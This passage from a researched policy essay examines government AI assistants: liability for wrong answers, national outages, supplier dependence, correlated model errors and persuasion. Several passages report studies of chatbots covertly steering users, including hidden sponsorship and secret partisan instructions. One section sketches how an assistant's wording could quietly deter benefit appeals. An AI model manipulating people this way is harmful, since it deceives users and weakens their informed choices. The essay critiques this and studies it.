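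The statement has to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", a test from a 1989 tax case, and the person must have disclosed all the relevant facts. A GOV.UK Chat answer would usually meet neither requirement, because it comes with a warning, which is a qualification, and people type one sentence into a chat box, not their full circumstances.

German social law is more generous. If a social insurance office gives someone wrong advice, courts can order it to treat her as if the advice had been right, so that a late application counts as on time. The office still can't grant anything the law rules out or pretend that facts were different. Richmond would probably have lost in Germany too, because nobody can undo a year's earnings. But the German rule does remedy missed deadlines and claims never made, which cause many of the worst losses from bad chatbot answers.

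### Warnings, guarantees and compensation

Governments have so far relied on warnings. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the British government's official transparency record of October 2025, states that the assistant doesn't replace official advice and that users should check the linked pages. The government offers no appeal because the assistant makes no decisions. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes how the designers tried not to overstate what the assistant can do, after users found it more capable than they had expected a government chatbot to be.

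Links and warnings help careful readers, but using them means doing the reading that the assistant was meant to spare them. People who struggle with official pages gain the most from a chatbot and are the least able to check its answers against those pages. Some pilot users told the Government Digital Service that Chat had saved them a phone call, so they must have relied on what it said. A government that counts those calls as savings can't consistently say that nobody should have relied on the answers.

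A warning works better when it names the assumption behind the answer. Adding "This is true only if your pension is your only income" would have fixed the winter fuel answer, while "AI can make mistakes" gives the reader nothing to check.

The state could also guarantee some answers. Australia's tax office issues private rulings, which bind it if the taxpayer has described her situation fully and correctly. Germany's tax offices also issue binding rulings, for a fee in larger cases. Both depend on an official who has all the facts in writing. The state could offer nearly the same guarantee when an assistant answers from fixed fields and official records, or with stored text that a lawyer has approved. Guaranteeing answers in free conversation would be riskier. MyCity's chatbot changed its answer when someone moved a single word, so people could rephrase a question until the model made a mistake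 and then hold the government to it.

Compensation would probably cost less than it sounds. Suppose one in ten of the 20,000 wrong answers leads to a loss, and the average loss is £300. Paying for all of them would cost £600,000 a month, or 60 pence a question. Staff time for a phone call costs several times that, since the Canadian agency's calls average 16 minutes. For the person who loses it, £300 may be the week's food money, but the state can spread the cost over a million questions, which is the ordinary argument for insurance. Paying compensation would also give the ministry a financial reason to find the errors.

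People who are given wrong answers have difficulty proving what happened and getting a ministry to pay. British departments can compensate people for bad administration, but mostly at their own discretion. In 2024 the parliamentary ombudsman recommended £1,000 to £2,950 each for women whom the government had told too late about a rise in their pension age. The government refused to pay that December.

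Wrong answers from a state assistant can be traced and corrected more easily than those from a helpline. GOV.UK Chat users sign in, and according to the transparency record the system keeps questions and answers for 12 months. If staff discover that the assistant has been giving a wrong answer about gifts of property, they could find everyone who received it and write to them. Canada's auditors found a recorded call in which the agency's reviewers had spotted the wrong advice, but nobody had told the caller. Twelve months is still a short time to keep these records, because the British tax authority can normally reassess someone for four years. LITRG advises people to keep their own record by taking screenshots.

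## Failures that reach everyone at once

A wrong answer from a state assistant harms people one at a time, but a breakdown affects everyone at once. If a flood closes one town's benefits office, people can go to the next town, and staff there can help clear the backlog afterwards. People have no such alternative when a national service goes down, which is why New Zealand's digital chief advised against copying Shanghai's single app. Supporters of competing assistants argue that if one fails, the others can carry on, which is true when the fault is in the assistant itself. But the three national outages described below began in underlying layers that competing assistants would also share.

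### Adding up the hours

To get an income certificate through an assistant, a citizen needs the assistant, the login, the data exchange layer and the tax registry to work at the same moment. If each part is up for a share *a* of the time and breaks down independently of the others, the whole chain is up for

*a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃ × *a*₄

If a service needs four parts to work at once, and each is available 99.5 per cent of the time and fails independently, the whole chain is available about 98 per cent of the time (0.995⁴ ≈ 0.980). Each part alone is down for about 44 hours a year, which many operators would call respectable, but the chain is down for about 174 hours, a little over a week.

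Now add a phone line whose clerks work from their own records. It is up 98 per cent of the time and depends on nothing in the chain. A citizen has no route at all only when the chain and the phone line are both down:

0.0199 × 0.02 × 8,760 ≈ 3.5 hours a year

But helpline clerks usually look people up in the same registry as the assistant, so they can't help when the registry is down. That leaves people with no route for at least 44 hours a year, more than twelve times as many. Adding more assistants would help less than the phone line does. Even if there were ten and at least one always worked, they would all need the same login, exchange layer and registry, and at least one of those three is down for about 131 hours a year.

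In practice, parts don't fail independently. One 17 December, a faulty configuration change at an Estonian data centre took down the state portal, the national login service and X-Road services together, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *No Christmas peace in cyberspace in December*. Overlapping failures reduce a chain's total downtime. If all four parts always failed at the same time, the chain would be down for 44 hours instead of 174. But when a service and its fallback tend to fail together, people spend more time without either, because the fallback is down when they need it.

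An annual average also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. Forty-four hours a year could mean seven minutes a day, which few people would notice, or a single outage lasting most of a weekend. In the South Korean outage described next, the last systems took 95 days to restore, which is as much downtime as a 99.5 per cent target allows in 52 years.

### Three national outages

| Case | Layer that failed | What stopped | Time to recover |
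|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2025 | the building that housed registries and portals | 709 systems | 95 days for the last of them |
| Ukraine, 2024 | registries | about 60 registries and over 20 Diia services | 32 days |
| Estonia, 2017 | digital identity | 760,000 ID cards | nearly 5 months for 95% of the cards in electronic use |

On 26 September 2025, workers at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion backup batteries out of a fifth-floor server room to keep any battery fire away from the computers. A spark from one battery started a fire. The official account is 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by the national AI strategy committee. The fire gutted one server room, but operators had to shut down the whole centre before dawn, which stopped every system in it. The Korea Times (2025), working from an early count of 647 systems,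 reported that 436 of them served the public. They included Government24, the portal where Koreans order official certificates, and the Internet Post Office.

No system at the centre ran live at two sites at once. One agency there told the committee's investigators that in March 2024 it had asked for a recovery site for a top-grade system. The centre refused a month later because it had not yet settled its policy. After the fire, staff had to restore much of the data by hand and buy new machines. By 14 November, 693 systems were running again in Daejeon, and the other 16 moved to a centre in Daegu by 30 December. Civil servants' shared cloud drive could not be recovered. It held more than 850 terabytes and had no backup, as Jennings-Trace (2025) reported in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The centre's director said there was no other significant loss, according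 to Asia Business Daily.

On 19 December 2024, an attack on the network of Ukraine's Ministry of Justice made its registries unavailable, including those for births and marriages, companies and property, without damaging the building. The Security Service of Ukraine's *russian intelligence services are involved in cyberattack on state registers* blames a group tied to Russian military intelligence. Officials concluded that the attackers had prepared in advance and got in by spreading malicious software, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine's Digital Sovereignty* (2025). Attacks of this kind may need less preparation in future. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated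 company network without human help, though nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access.

Diia itself escaped the attack. It stores no personal data and only fetches it from registries, as UNN's *Diia has suspended some of its services* explains, and its operators cut the connection once they detected the attack. Over 20 services still stopped, including online marriage applications and car re-registration, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine suffers largest cyberattack since 2022*. The ministry's call centre went down too. The public service counters in Chuhuiv, a town near Kharkiv, could no longer register a business or a change of address, because the clerks there use the same registries. Chuguiv community's *A number of services at the Administrative Service Centers are temporarily unavailable* also lists new claims for homes damaged in the war among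 the unavailable services.

Registrars kept recording births, deaths and marriages on paper, and notaries did the same with wills. Commissions could still handle some existing claims for destroyed homes because the register of damaged and destroyed property ran separately. The government also suspended the legal deadlines for procedures that needed the ministry's registries. Civil status records were restored on 4 January, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine restores marriage registers, improves mobilisation deferral after Russian large-scale cyberattack* (2025). On 20 January the ministry announced that all the registries were ready for work, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack* (2025).

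Diia.AI did not exist at the time of the attack. If it had, it could probably have kept issuing income certificates, which come from tax service records that the attack did not reach, while failing at anything that needed a birth record.

In 2017, Estonia's registries and networks were working properly, but the government could no longer be certain who was using them. An Estonian ID card contains a secret key for signing and a matching public key that lets others check the signature. These cards' public keys included a number *N* = *p* × *q*, and signatures were safe only as long as nobody could work out the two large primes *p* and *q* from *N*. The chips had picked their primes using a shortcut that left a pattern in them, so an attacker with enough computing power could in theory have found the primes and signed documents as the card's owner. The manufacturer, Infineon, had sold chips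 with this flaw for at least a billion devices worldwide, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018).

A group of researchers gave the warning on 30 August. Neither the vendor nor the official notification channels had done so. Estonia kept the cards in use for two months while engineers prepared a fix, and held local elections with online voting during that time. On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. They extended office hours and set up weekend desks in shopping centres, and within about a month some 330,000 cards had been updated, according to the authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Its final count, *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), gives 494,000 updated cards and no known case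 of misuse.

Two backups kept this from being much worse. The chips already contained other signing methods, so a software update could switch to one of them without anyone having to replace the cards. People could also log in with mobile-ID, which uses a key on the phone, and 26,000 more people signed up for it. Close to 5,000 public and private services relied on the card, and the authority judged that for most of them, showing up in person and signing by hand was no longer an acceptable substitute.

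Using several assistants would not have prevented any of these outages. Duplication in the underlying systems helped, such as a second login or a register that ran independently. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, recommends depending less on one identity platform and encouraging several alternatives. For American agencies that keep a commercial login alongside Login.gov, it is the only other way in if Login.gov fails, though they may see it as a duplicate cost.

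Splitting government systems up also has drawbacks. Estonia could fix identity cards on their owners' home computers because one authority ran the whole scheme. Spreading systems across many buildings doesn't make each building safer. In June 2025, nearly 70 per cent of the facilities that ran South Korea's most important public systems had no separate battery room. A fire at one of them would stop only the systems there, but a request that needs records from six buildings fails if any one of them is down.

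### Depending on a model supplier

The language model is one more part that can fail, and the government usually doesn't own it. America.gov and Diia.AI both depend on outside models. In April 2025 Ukraine's security council discussed the country's reliance on foreign technology suppliers and called for more domestic products.

Suppliers routinely retire old versions of their models, normally with months of notice, and a government then has to retest its assistant on another version. Britain managed a bigger change when it moved GOV.UK Chat from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, but it had planned that switch. With only a week's warning, the team would have to adapt the system prompt, rerun the tests and check the filters while the public waited.

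Price increases are a smaller risk than they sound, at least for an assistant that only answers questions. If an answer costs 2 pence in computing, a million questions a month cost £20,000, and a tenfold increase would bring the bill to only £200,000. A million 16-minute phone calls, with staff at £15 an hour, cost £4 million. But the supplier's bargaining position improves once the government has closed its call centre, because hiring and training staff again takes much longer than negotiating a contract.

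Sanctions can cut off a customer who has not broken the contract. The United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, and he then lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself, but the court later decided to move to open-source office software. A government in a dispute with its supplier's home country could lose access to its AI assistant in the same way.

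The least visible risk is an update that changes how the model behaves. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4 the same tests in March and in June. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent under the same product name. Operators can protect themselves by fixing the version they use and rerunning their own test questions before they accept a new one. These tests will still miss some small declines. If the error rate is around 5 per cent and the operator draws 2,000 questions for each test, a difference of less than about 1.4 percentage points could be chance, but a rise of one point would add 10,000 wrong answers in every million. Using the same questions both times narrows the margin somewhat, and releasing the new version to one user in a hundred first limits the damage.

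A government could avoid all four problems by running a model with openly published weights on its own machines. It would then choose when to update the model, and nobody could withdraw it. But it would also be responsible for the machines, and the Daejeon fire happened in a government-run data centre.

### When every assistant makes the same mistake

An assistant can also run without interruption and still misinform everyone in the same way. Suppose a country has three assistants and each gets 5 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent, of questions, so someone who checks a wrong answer with the other two will nearly always discover the mistake. If their errors coincide completely, all three are wrong on the same 5 per cent of questions, and checking will not reveal the mistake.

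In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published what is now the standard model of this problem, which they called algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. Two firms hire from the same pool, each ranking the candidates and taking the best one left. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. In some versions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, but their hires are worse overall than if both had kept their recruiters. This happens because the second firm picks from the same ranking, with the same mistakes, while a separate recruiter would have judged the candidates independently. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes the mechanism as errors that correlate across adopters.

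Government agencies don't compete for citizens, so the model doesn't apply exactly, but they can fall into the same trap. Each of twenty agencies can sensibly buy the most accurate AI system on the market, but together they remove the second opinion that a citizen could once get by asking another office.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way of measuring the effect in 2022 and called it outcome homogenisation. In outline, one divides how often all the systems fail the same person by how often that would happen if they failed independently:

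*H* = (observed share whom every system fails) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)

Here *f* is each system's own failure rate, and *H* = 1 means the systems fail independently. If the three assistants above were all wrong on the same 1 per cent of questions, *H* would be 0.01 / 0.000125 = 80.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had guessed among the wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that buying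 the two best products on the market is a poor way to get independent opinions.

In that study, a Google model and a model from the company Writer each got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong, and their wrong answers were almost always the same, although neither company had publicly stated a connection. An agency that bought one product to check the other would have missed almost all of these errors.

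These agreement figures measure how alike the wrong answers are, not how often two models are wrong together. Many questions to government, such as "Do I have to report this?", have only two possible answers, so two assistants that both get one wrong automatically agree. For these questions, it matters more how often the assistants fail on the same question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that, out of more than 12,000 exam questions, all 37 models tested got the same 160 wrong. If every model had been wrong on a random half of the questions, the chance of all 37 missing any particular one would have been less than one in a hundred billion.

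Part of this is simply that some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture (2026)* argues that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first deciding what independent models would look like, and that how one accounts for the difficulty of the questions changes the result. The earlier example of simple and complicated cases shows how much this matters. There, an assistant was wrong on 0.5 per cent of simple questions, 15.5 per cent of the complicated tenth and 2 per cent overall. Give a country three such assistants that share no flaw whatever and find the same questions hard. Multiplying the overall rates predicts that all three are wrong on 0.02³, or 8 questions in a million. Working it out by type gives

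0.9 × 0.005³ + 0.1 × 0.155³ ≈ 0.00037

or about 370 in a million, 47 times as many. A researcher would be right to say that this isn't monoculture. For a separated carer with irregular hours it makes no difference, since she still has three assistants telling her the same wrong thing.

Researchers also disagree about how much harm a monoculture does. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that it makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and finds a stronger objection in the information lost by using only one algorithm. Kim and colleagues simulated the first problem with job applicants. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of candidates as ranked by a randomly chosen language model, and around 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had chosen candidates at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. But some of those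 applicants were presumably a bad fit for the job, in which case all twenty rejections were correct. The information argument applies more directly to state assistants. When two assistants give conflicting answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so comparing their answers shows the operator which questions to check.

Assistants that retrieve the correct official page will make fewer mistakes than models answering exam questions from memory. But if they all retrieve the same outdated page, they will all be wrong, whatever model they use.

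### Phone lines, drills and spare models

A fallback has to handle the surge in demand when the main service fails. If an assistant normally handles 100,000 questions a day and a fifth of its users call a helpline when it fails, the helpline would receive 20,000 calls. At 16 minutes each, those calls would take over 5,300 hours, or a full day's work for about 700 people. A helpline that had been reduced to 150 staff because the assistant worked well could answer about a fifth of them.

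A backup also needs to run on separate infrastructure. When the Daejeon fire cut off South Korea's system for reporting infectious diseases, the disease control agency took urgent cases through its call centre. Within a day it had also set up a form where local health centres could report less urgent cases. The form was on a commercial website that did not depend on Daejeon, and it asked only for essentials and no names. After the official system came back a month later, staff compared the totals for the main diseases and found 3,913 cases in the improvised records and 4,098 in the official ones.

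While Government24 could not issue proof of entry or nationality, the Korean Ministry of Justice also directed people to their nearest immigration office and waived the fee (*국가정보자원관리원 화재 관련 사실증명 발급 안내문*, 2025). Counters in Ukraine could do much less because the registries themselves were gone. A counter could keep a read-only copy of the previous night's records, which would be enough for most certificates. Staff could not use it to register anything new, and every extra copy gives attackers another target, so it should hold only the few fields that a clerk needs in an emergency.

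The cheapest protection is to extend deadlines when the service fails, which requires no computers. Ukraine suspended deadlines, so people did not have to meet them while the state's services were down. A law could make this automatic by extending any deadline by the length of the outage.

Fallbacks that nobody uses tend to stop working. South Korea now requires agencies with a recovery site to hold a realistic drill at least once a year. Its nuclear power company had already cut the power to its headquarters without warning to test whether the backup site took over. Drills like that interrupt real services, so they need a manager who is willing to take the blame. The equivalent for a state assistant would be to switch it off for a morning and count how many people still got the service they needed.

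A spare language model also needs regular use. An unused one will have a system prompt written for the main model and no recent test results. Sending it 5% of ordinary questions every day would keep it ready and show where its answers differ from the main model's.

The spare model could also serve as a limited check on the main one. If each model answers 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 per cent of questions. Staff who review every disagreement then see 9.5 per cent. If the spare model is wrong half the time when the main one is, both are wrong on 2.5 per cent. Staff then see 5 per cent, or 50,000 questions in a million, and half of the main model's mistakes still reach the public. A government therefore has reason to choose a spare model that makes different mistakes from the main one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026)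 cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so choosing a different model need not always mean giving up accuracy.

Most of this costs money. As part of its repair plans, South Korea's government budgeted 212 billion won in 2026 to run 13 important systems live at two sites, about 16 billion won (roughly $11 million) each. Copying the data of another 121 systems to a second site, without servers ready to take over, came to under 1 billion won each. The government therefore sorted its 15,000 or so systems into four grades. The top grade must recover within an hour and the lowest within three weeks, according to *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026).

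The strategy committee proposed, as one criterion for these grades, whether people have another way to get the service. An assistant that runs alongside open counters and working phone lines could reasonably be placed in the lowest grade, with agency home pages and office messengers. If the counters close, the assistant, the login and every registry it relies on belong in the grade that requires a second live site. A ministry that closes counters to save on rent should subtract the cost of those second sites from the savings.

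## Steering what citizens believe and choose

A state assistant that never broke down or gave a wrong answer could still change what people decide. Suppose the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has refused a woman's claim for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. She has a month to ask the department to look again, and if it still refuses, she can appeal for free to an independent tribunal. She asks the government's assistant whether it is worth appealing.

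That question has many truthful answers. The table lists seven ways the assistant could make her less likely to appeal. Each would make her more likely to appeal if reversed.

| Means | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Order | mentions making a new claim next year first, and appealing last |
| Default | closes her case after 30 days unless she asks it to start an appeal |
| Omission | explains the right to appeal but leaves out the charities that would help her for free |
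| Framing | tells her that tribunals overturn only about 4 per cent of the department's decisions |
| Effort | offers to fill in a new claim for her, but gives her a form to print if she wants to appeal |
| Tailoring | remembers that she panics in formal settings, so describes the hearing in detail |
| Open argument | advises her not to appeal and answers her objections one by one |

The 4 per cent roughly matches the department's own statistics, but claimants win about two in three hearings. Both figures are correct, because the 4 per cent is a share of all decisions, including awards that nobody disputes and refusals that nobody takes to a tribunal. An answer that gave only the lower figure would pass an accuracy check.

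Most of these methods are nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word in 2008, defined a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters people's behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Open argument is different because the woman can see what the assistant is trying to do and argue back.

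### What an ordinary nudge achieves

Many governments have teams, often called nudge units, that test small changes to official letters and emails. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) covers every trial that two such units had run in the United States, one working with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. In a typical trial, some people got the usual letter and others got a simpler or more personal one, and the unit compared how many in each group did what the letter asked, such as rejoining a savings plan.

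The final sample had 126 trials covering more than 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent. DellaVigna and Linos applied the same selection rules to 26 trials in academic journals and found an average effect of 8.7 points.

Much of the difference comes from which results get published. The typical nudge in the academic sample went to only 484 people, too few to reliably detect an effect much smaller than 6.3 points. Small trials that happened to produce a big effect got into journals, while the others mostly went unpublished. DellaVigna and Linos attributed the whole gap to this in their working paper. In the version published in 2022, they put it at about 70 per cent and explained most of the rest by the kinds of nudge, since academics more often met people face to face. The nudge units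 handed over all their results, so 1.4 points is the better guide to what a government gets from rewording a letter.

The average effect of a nudge is a poor guide to the effect of defaults, which government nudge units could hardly ever change and which DellaVigna and Linos left out of their analysis. From 2012, British employers had to enrol staff in a workplace pension unless they opted out, and the share of eligible employees saving in one rose from 55 per cent to 88 per cent within a decade. Employers also had to pay in, so the default didn't cause all of the rise, but the rise is more than twenty times the average effect of a nudge.

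The effort an option takes can also strongly affect whether people choose it. The economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) found that when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices, where staff had helped people apply for disability benefits, the number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16 per cent and stayed down, although the rules on who qualified had not changed. People with little education lost out most. A letter can do little to reduce effort beyond using plainer words, but an AI assistant that completes one form and not another changes it a lot.

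The order of options seems to matter less in a chat, at least for small purchases. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. On a search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. In a chat that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance.

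The researchers then told the chatbot to steer people towards the sponsored books, and 61.2 per cent chose one. The five AI models they tried were about equally persuasive. Of the people steered, 22.3 per cent reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 40.7 per cent still chose a sponsored book and 14.6 per cent reported noticing any bias. Warning people beforehand and labelling the books "Sponsored" reduced the share choosing one from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could also be due to chance.

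Most people would think harder about losing thousands of pounds a year than about choosing between two novels. But the woman with the refused claim depends on the assistant more than the book buyers did, because she has no way to judge her chances at a tribunal, whereas readers can tell from a description whether they'd like a novel.

### What a conversation can do to an opinion

Most experiments on persuasion by AI have used politics, where researchers can measure opinions before and after a chat. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The average persuasive chat moved participants' agreement with a statement by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. A conversation changed opinion 41 to 52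 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence changed people's views more than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, but it also made the models less accurate. Claims by one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was told to rely on information, and 78 per cent of the time under other instructions. Combining every technique shifted views by an estimated 15.9 points. Those chats contained about 22 checkable claims each, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

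The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, and a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. So an assistant that draws only on correct official pages might persuade people just as well as a careless one, and accuracy checks would catch only the careless one.

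A study of real elections found smaller effects. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support moved by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that lasted a month. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in about six minutes. These effects are large compared with those of political advertising, which usually shifts votes by less than one point. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

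When the same team tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure about legalising psychedelic drugs, the chatbots shifted opinion by more than ten points, probably because most people had made up their minds about Trump but not about psychedelics. Whether to appeal against a benefit decision is much more like the psychedelics question, because few people have thought about it before the decision arrives.

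By 2026, AI models were more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched them against champion debaters and professional canvassers, with cash prizes for the most persuasive humans. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and how strongly they felt that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made.

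When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections that are a year away, but less so about the woman with the refused claim, because the effect only has to last the month she has to act.

### Getting people to act

Getting people to act is different from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could get people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, people the AI had tried to persuade were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to it about something neutral.

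Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the AI's effect on opinions had almost no correlation with its effect on petition signing. Presenting many facts changed opinions most but raised signing the least of eight methods, though still by about 16 points. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with a petition, but it got signatures mostly from people who already agreed.

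Many people whose claims are refused already think the department got it wrong. An assistant set up to encourage appeals could help them plan one, for example by asking which day this week they'll phone an adviser. If its operator preferred fewer appeals, the assistant could answer only the question asked, without arguing against appealing. The petition experiments tested only encouragement, so they can't show how well an assistant would discourage people.

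### Steering that nobody intended

An AI system can shift citizens' opinions even if no one in government intends it to. In a study described in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read a summary that GPT-4o wrote without being told to take a side. Readers of the AI summaries had slightly more liberal opinions of the events than Wikipedia readers. The information was accurate, so the difference came from how the model framed it. Daniel Karell, the senior author, called the effects modest but thought they could add up for someone who asks chatbots for facts all the time.

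Hidden instructions can do the same on purpose. In a University of Washington study, participants discussed obscure subjects, such as a wildlife law of 1900, with chatbots that had secret instructions like "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat". PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that the bots shifted participants' opinions, and UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) adds that they often did so by reframing the topic. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that framing alone could change how people voted on US defence spending. Among its 336 participants, those whose chatbot presented the subject in terms of particular values made different choices from those with a neutral one.

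A line in a state assistant's system prompt such as "be concise and don't encourage unnecessary disputes" might look like a routine improvement to the person who wrote it. Edits like this could change answers about benefits as easily as America.gov's answers about politics, and fewer journalists would be checking.

### The missing trial

All these experiments used paid participants, and none involved a government's own assistant or a decision about a real claim. A government could settle the matter by randomly assigning claimants to different versions of its assistant and counting how many in each group applied or appealed. Nudge units have run trials like this with letters for years.

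Without such a trial, the experiments could overstate or understate how much a state assistant would persuade people. They could overstate it because people use state assistants much less than the participants used theirs. In the app pilot of GOV.UK Chat, people asked about four questions each in four weeks, whereas the average chat in the 2025 experiments ran to seven turns on a single subject. Short answers also leave little room for the many claims that persuaded participants. The experiments could understate the effect because people consult a state assistant when they are making a decision, and they think of it as official. They may also never hear another side, while a voter hears several.

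### How big a small effect is

Suppose 10 million people a year ask a state assistant about a benefit they could apply for, worth £2,000 a year, and a change in the assistant's wording makes each of them 1.4 percentage points less likely to apply. There would be 140,000 fewer applicants, and the government would save £280 million a year without changing a law. This assumes that nudging people away from a benefit works as well as nudging them towards one. The nudge units' trials don't establish that, though the closures of Social Security offices suggest that making it harder to apply is very effective at deterring people.

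An operator that wanted to know whether the new wording had this effect could find out. To compare two groups, it needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people in each, where *p* is the share who normally apply and *d* is the difference it wants to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If half of people apply and *d* is 0.014, then *n* is 20,000. At the 17.2 per cent that was normal in the nudge units' trials, it is about 11,000.

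With a million questions a month, the operator could find 40,000 people within a fortnight, even if each asked ten questions. An outsider couldn't run the test because she can't choose which version people get, and she could only watch the national totals. If 5 million of the 10 million would normally apply, the new wording would cut the total to 4.86 million, a fall of less than 3 per cent. A good year for jobs could produce the same fall. The 140,000 people who didn't apply because of the new wording would notice nothing, since each would have received a polite, accurate answer and made up her own mind.

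### Whether a government may do this

Thaler and Sunstein begin their defence of nudging with a school cafeteria. Somebody has to decide which food goes at the front, and whatever goes there will sell better. Since every layout has some effect, the manager may as well put the fruit first. Thaler and Sunstein want governments to use only nudges that make people better off, as they themselves judge it, and that are easy to avoid. They also borrow a test from the philosopher John Rawls, that a government shouldn't use any method it wouldn't be willing to defend in public.

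The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in 2017 that data had changed what nudging is. An ordinary nudge, such as putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria, is visible and the same for everybody. Systems that she called "hypernudges" track each person and keep adjusting what they show according to how that person responds, so nobody else sees the same thing. Yeung doubted that clicking "I agree" on a privacy notice could make this legitimate, because people can't meaningfully consent to an influence they can't see or follow.

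The usual reply is that steering is unavoidable, as in the cafeteria example. An assistant has to mention something first, and it has to leave most things out to keep its answer readable. If every answer steers people, critics can object only to where it steers them, not to steering itself.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch pointed out in 2010 that although our choices are always subject to influences, this doesn't make it all right for someone to shape them deliberately. An assistant that lists options by deadline, or in the order the law sets them out, will affect what people choose. So will an assistant whose operator tested twenty orders and kept the one that produced the fewest appeals. The two lists may even be the same, but the operator who tested the orders used people's habits against them to reduce appeals, and most people would feel cheated if they found out.

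The first of Thaler and Sunstein's rules is also harder to apply to a ministry than to a cafeteria manager, who has no stake in how much fruit the children eat. The Department for Work and Pensions pays the benefits its claimants ask about. A nudge towards claiming usually meets the rule, since people who are entitled to money generally want it. A nudge away from an appeal could meet it if the appeal is hopeless and the hearing would make the claimant ill. But that nudge saves the department money whether or not it helps the claimant, so the department is badly placed to judge.

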